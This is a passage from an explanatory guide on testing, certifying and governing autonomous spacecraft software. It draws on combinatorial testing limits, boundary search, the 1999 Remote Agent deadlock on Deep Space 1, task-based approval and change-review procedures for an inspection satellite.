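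They also need to know why the software was wrong. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) divides a machine's decision into perceiving, reasoning and selecting an action. A satellite approaching a tumbling target may misjudge the rotation, measure it correctly but miscalculate where a solar panel will swing, or get both right but accept too much risk. These errors look the same from outside but need different repairs.

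Correct behaviour can also mislead testers. In an example from the Pentagon's guidebook, a car's vision software may trigger a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, so it would pass every test that used a real stop sign. To catch this, testers need a record of the software's intermediate conclusions, which the department calls "cognitive instrumentation". The equipment is costly to build and produces a lot of data, and a learned model may still be hard to understand even with it.

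Sparrow and colleagues also warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. If one of an agency's ten identical inspection satellites makes an error, the agency can't count on the other nine to avoid it.

### Why tests can't cover everything

Suppose the team describes each approach by ten conditions, such as the angle of the sun, the target's rotation and the remaining fuel, and picks five values for each condition. That gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one test a minute, day and night, the team would need more than 18 years to test them all. The Department of Defense thinks the number for a real autonomous system could easily be in the billions or trillions.

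A common shortcut is to cover every *pair* of values instead of every full combination. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 to cover. Since one test covers 45 of them, at least 25 tests are needed, and software can usually find a set of a few dozen that covers them all. If the satellite fails whenever the sun is low and the target is dark, one of those tests will reveal it.

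The shortcut misses many failures that need three conditions together. There are 15,000 three-way combinations and each test covers 120, so 50 tests cover at most 6,000 and miss at least 60% of the combinations.

How much this matters depends on how many conditions real failures involve. NIST reports that one or two factors trigger most software failures, that fewer and fewer involve three or more, and that it has seen none that needed more than six. It cites several studies in which testing combinations of four to six factors detected every fault that exhaustive testing had found. Covering the satellite's four-way combinations would take at least 625 tests, and covering its six-way combinations at least 15,625. Both are far fewer than 9.8 million, but the tests would cover only the conditions and values the team listed. If the cameras fail only when the sun is at 37 degrees, tests at 20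 and 40 degrees may both pass.

Boundary search helps with the values between those on the list. Testers use a simulation to look for where a small change in conditions switches the satellite's behaviour. If it approaches a target that isn't rotating but refuses one that turns at 1 degree per second, the testers try half a degree per second, then keep halving the remaining range. Ten runs locate the threshold to within about a thousandth of a degree per second. The testers then repeat the search at other sun angles. If the threshold jumps from 0.4 to 0.7 degrees per second at one angle, that angle is a good place for expensive tests with real cameras.

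Halving the range finds only one point where the result flips, and there may be others. The Department of Defense therefore combines boundary search with a search for outliers, isolated results that don't fit the pattern around them. Both searches depend on a simulation that represents the real system well enough, so testers have to check the boundaries they find against real equipment.

### Remote Agent

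In May 1999 NASA's Remote Agent became the first AI planner to control a spacecraft. It flew on Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technology. Controllers gave Remote Agent goals, such as running the ion engine for no more than 12 hours. Its planner worked out how to achieve them, its executive carried out the plan, and a third component diagnosed faults.

*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes how the team tested Remote Agent. The most realistic ground test benches ran in real time and were heavily booked, and the team managed only ten tests in four weeks on one of them. It therefore ran most tests on cheaper simulators, including 269 planner tests that it repeated for six software versions.

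The automatically generated planner tests covered only pairs of values, so they missed a problem that depended on three: how long the engine took to start, how soon the spacecraft could next take navigation pictures, and how long it took to turn towards the first asteroid. The testers had also assumed that no turn would last more than 20 minutes, but some could take over an hour. The project then compressed the planned six-day experiment into two days. This schedule change alone removed the spare time between activities and made planning harder than in the team's tests, and the planner began to run out of time while searching for a plan.

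By then it was too late to redo all the tests, so the team concentrated on when the planner might have to make a new plan. This could happen at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. The engineers identified 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near and between them. They found two more bugs, calculated that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of the possible moments, or about 14 minutes in total, and wrote procedures for that case. This manual boundary search worked because the engineers knew the planner well enough to predict where its behaviour would change.

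#### The deadlock

The experiment began on 17 May. The software should have switched off the ion engine by the next morning, but it had not. Two tasks in the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain the deadlock in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. One task checked a counter for new signals and, if there were none, slept until the next one arrived. In flight, a signal arrived after the check but before the task fell asleep, so the task missed it and stayed asleep. The other task was waiting for a reply and sent nothing more. The remedy is to make checking the counter and going to sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt.

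The team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). That many clean runs would normally be enough to show the reliability that US regulators require of a rocket's abort system, but only if the flight resembles the tests. The order in which tasks run depends on everything else the computer is doing, and nobody had anticipated the conditions in flight. None of the ten conditions in the satellite's coverage calculation would have caught the bug either, because it was a timing fault.

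Model checking, in which a program works through every order in which tasks can run, could have found the deadlock. In 1997 researchers at NASA's Ames centre had used it on another part of the executive and found five errors, one of which had the same pattern as the later deadlock. Programmers wrote the faulty code after that study ended, and nobody checked it in the same way. After the failure in flight, the researchers took up a challenge to find the bug without being told where it was. They picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code on a Friday, and by Sunday they had a model that reproduced the deadlock, whose pattern some of them recognised from 1997.

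In the 1997 study, translating the code into a form the model checker could use took about 12 person-weeks alone. Searching new code for a mistake the project had already made would have taken much less work. The Pentagon's guidebook similarly recommends reviewing past failures for patterns.

#### The patch that stayed on the ground

The team found the cause by late Tuesday afternoon and wrote a correction. Overnight it also designed and tested a new six-hour experiment to cover the remaining objectives. The mission's managers approved the experiment but rejected the correction because the team had not tested it enough. They considered the deadlock very unlikely to recur in six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did. A single command could also shut Remote Agent down.

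Leaving the bug in place was sensible for a six-hour run. It would be much harder to defend on a mission lasting years, where the same small risk would return every day.

The second run also had a problem, a lost message that left the software with a false but harmless estimate of the engine's state. Bernard and colleagues report that Remote Agent met 100% of its objectives, which is true because the objectives were lists of abilities to demonstrate. It would not have met a pass criterion such as "the engine stops when the plan requires it".

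### Widening permission one task at a time

No set of tests can cover everything, so a project has to decide how much to let the system do on incomplete evidence. Under task-based certification, testers approve the system for particular tasks, much as a trainee pilot earns one qualification at a time. The Department of Defense would let a system start limited work on the tasks it has mastered and withhold approval for the rest.

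The inspection satellite could first earn approval to hold its position at 1 kilometre, then to approach to 100 metres, and only later to circle at 50 metres. Jones, Stafford and colleagues, in *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy*, suggest looking for spacecraft near the end of their lives to use in tests of autonomy. Before approaching a silent satellite, the agency could practise on one of its own old ones, because it can tell exactly how that satellite is turning from the data it sends.

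Each approval should name the task, the operating envelope and the software version. It should also cover tasks in combination. Separate tests of circling and retreating, for example, could both have missed the danger of retreating from the far side of the target. The Department of Defense concedes that realistic scenarios take time and money to build and that judging performance in them can be partly subjective.

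*Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, a British proposal by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, would make approval of autonomous systems provisional. Britain approves road users by inspecting the vehicle and licensing the driver, but an autonomous system is partly both. Under the proposal, a system would receive interim accreditation when it first deploys and full accreditation only after extensive safe use, and the authorities could withdraw either at any time. The researchers were still checking the proposal through interviews when they published it in 2024, so it has no record of results yet. The power to withdraw approval is probably its most useful part, provided someone collects the evidence needed to justify using it.

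### Recording what goes wrong

Spacecraft operators often don't share that evidence. In 2021 a partnership of the US Air Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, identified eleven obstacles to trusting autonomous spacecraft. One was that nobody collects and publishes data on spacecraft anomalies. It was the only obstacle that most of the partnership's experts thought needed little new technology. The difficulties are organisational, such as manufacturers' reluctance to share data with each other.

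According to Jones and colleagues, the partnership recommends that future missions be required to store data on anomalies, and that a trial group of existing missions agree on a format and share their records. The records would include the spacecraft's own measurements and notes by the people who dealt with the problem. Congress has considered a similar repository for autonomous weapons.

For the ConOps, the record should also include retreats, overruled decisions and near misses, along with the mode and software version at the time. It has to count uneventful approaches too, because six retreats in ten approaches suggest a serious problem, but six in a thousand may not. Good records helped Remote Agent's engineers. The software had sent a message to Earth for each significant event, so they could tell at once that it was still running but had stopped carrying out its plan, which ruled out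 several other explanations.

### Changes that should reopen the document

People often find new uses for equipment. The US military built the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, to hit stationary targets, and aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. The Department of Defense expects autonomous systems to acquire new uses too, but testers will have to prove that those systems can handle changes a human crew would have worked out for itself. For example, a driverless vehicle designed for well-marked American roads may have to drive on the left in Britain. Developers should therefore review the ConOps whenever the target, place or schedule changes, even if the software stays the same.

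Teams should at least repeat the failure path tests whenever the software changes. Remote Agent's engineers had to justify every late change to a board of senior colleagues. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten, because each fix could introduce new faults and there was no time to look for them. Instead of fixing a bug, the team often restricted what the spacecraft would do so that the bug couldn't occur. This is reasonable, but each restriction further limits the operating envelope. If it is recorded only in an engineer's notes and not in the ConOps, the next controller may ask for exactly what the team meant to avoid.

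Retrained models need more caution because a better average can hide a worse result in a rare case. A new model might classify 98 targets in 100 correctly, up from 96, but fail on dark targets that the old one handled well. Systems that keep learning in use can develop the same problem without anyone deciding to update them. The Department of Defense describes test results for these systems as a snapshot and gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid everything brown. Such a system can also gradually lose its original training for rare but important situations.

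The inspection satellite's team should compare the old and new models on every failure path, case by case, and repeat the boundary search in case the decision now flips at a different point. The old model's record of safe approaches doesn't carry over to the new one. The team can build a new record cautiously by running the new model alongside the old one for several inspections, without giving it any authority, and examining each case where they disagree. The same applies when an outside supplier replaces the model, so the contract has to require notice before any update.

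Gradual changes in how people use the system are the hardest to notice because nobody announces them. The ConOps may describe a controller studying the pictures before she permits an approach, while the log shows that most permissions now come within 15 seconds. The pictures may be clear enough to judge in that time, or the approval may have become a formality. Someone has to find out which is true, and then change either the practice or the document.

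Anyone who works with the satellite should be able to ask for a review. The person who wants a change shouldn't decide that it is too small to need a review, because that person usually has a deadline to meet. The team gives that decision to a change board of an engineer, a controller and a tester from outside the project. The mission director decides whether to accept any remaining risk.

| Change | What the team must reopen | Who decides | What the satellite may do meanwhile |
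|---|---|---|---|
| A target with longer solar panels | The operating envelope, the retreat path and the register entry on drawings | Mission director, after the imaging lead signs | Inspect other targets |
| New navigation software | All failure path tests and the approvals for each task | Change board | Continue with the old version |
| A retrained model for judging whether the target is steady | The boundary search, the failure path tests and the controller's training | Change board, then mission director | Use the old model, with the new one running alongside |
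| Controllers approve faster than the ConOps assumes | The role allocation and the hold point procedure | Mission director, after talking to the controllers | Wait at 1 kilometre until a second controller agrees |

The board also compares the ConOps with the anomaly record once a year, even if no one has asked for a change. If the review is overdue, the satellite's approval to go closer than 1 kilometre lapses.
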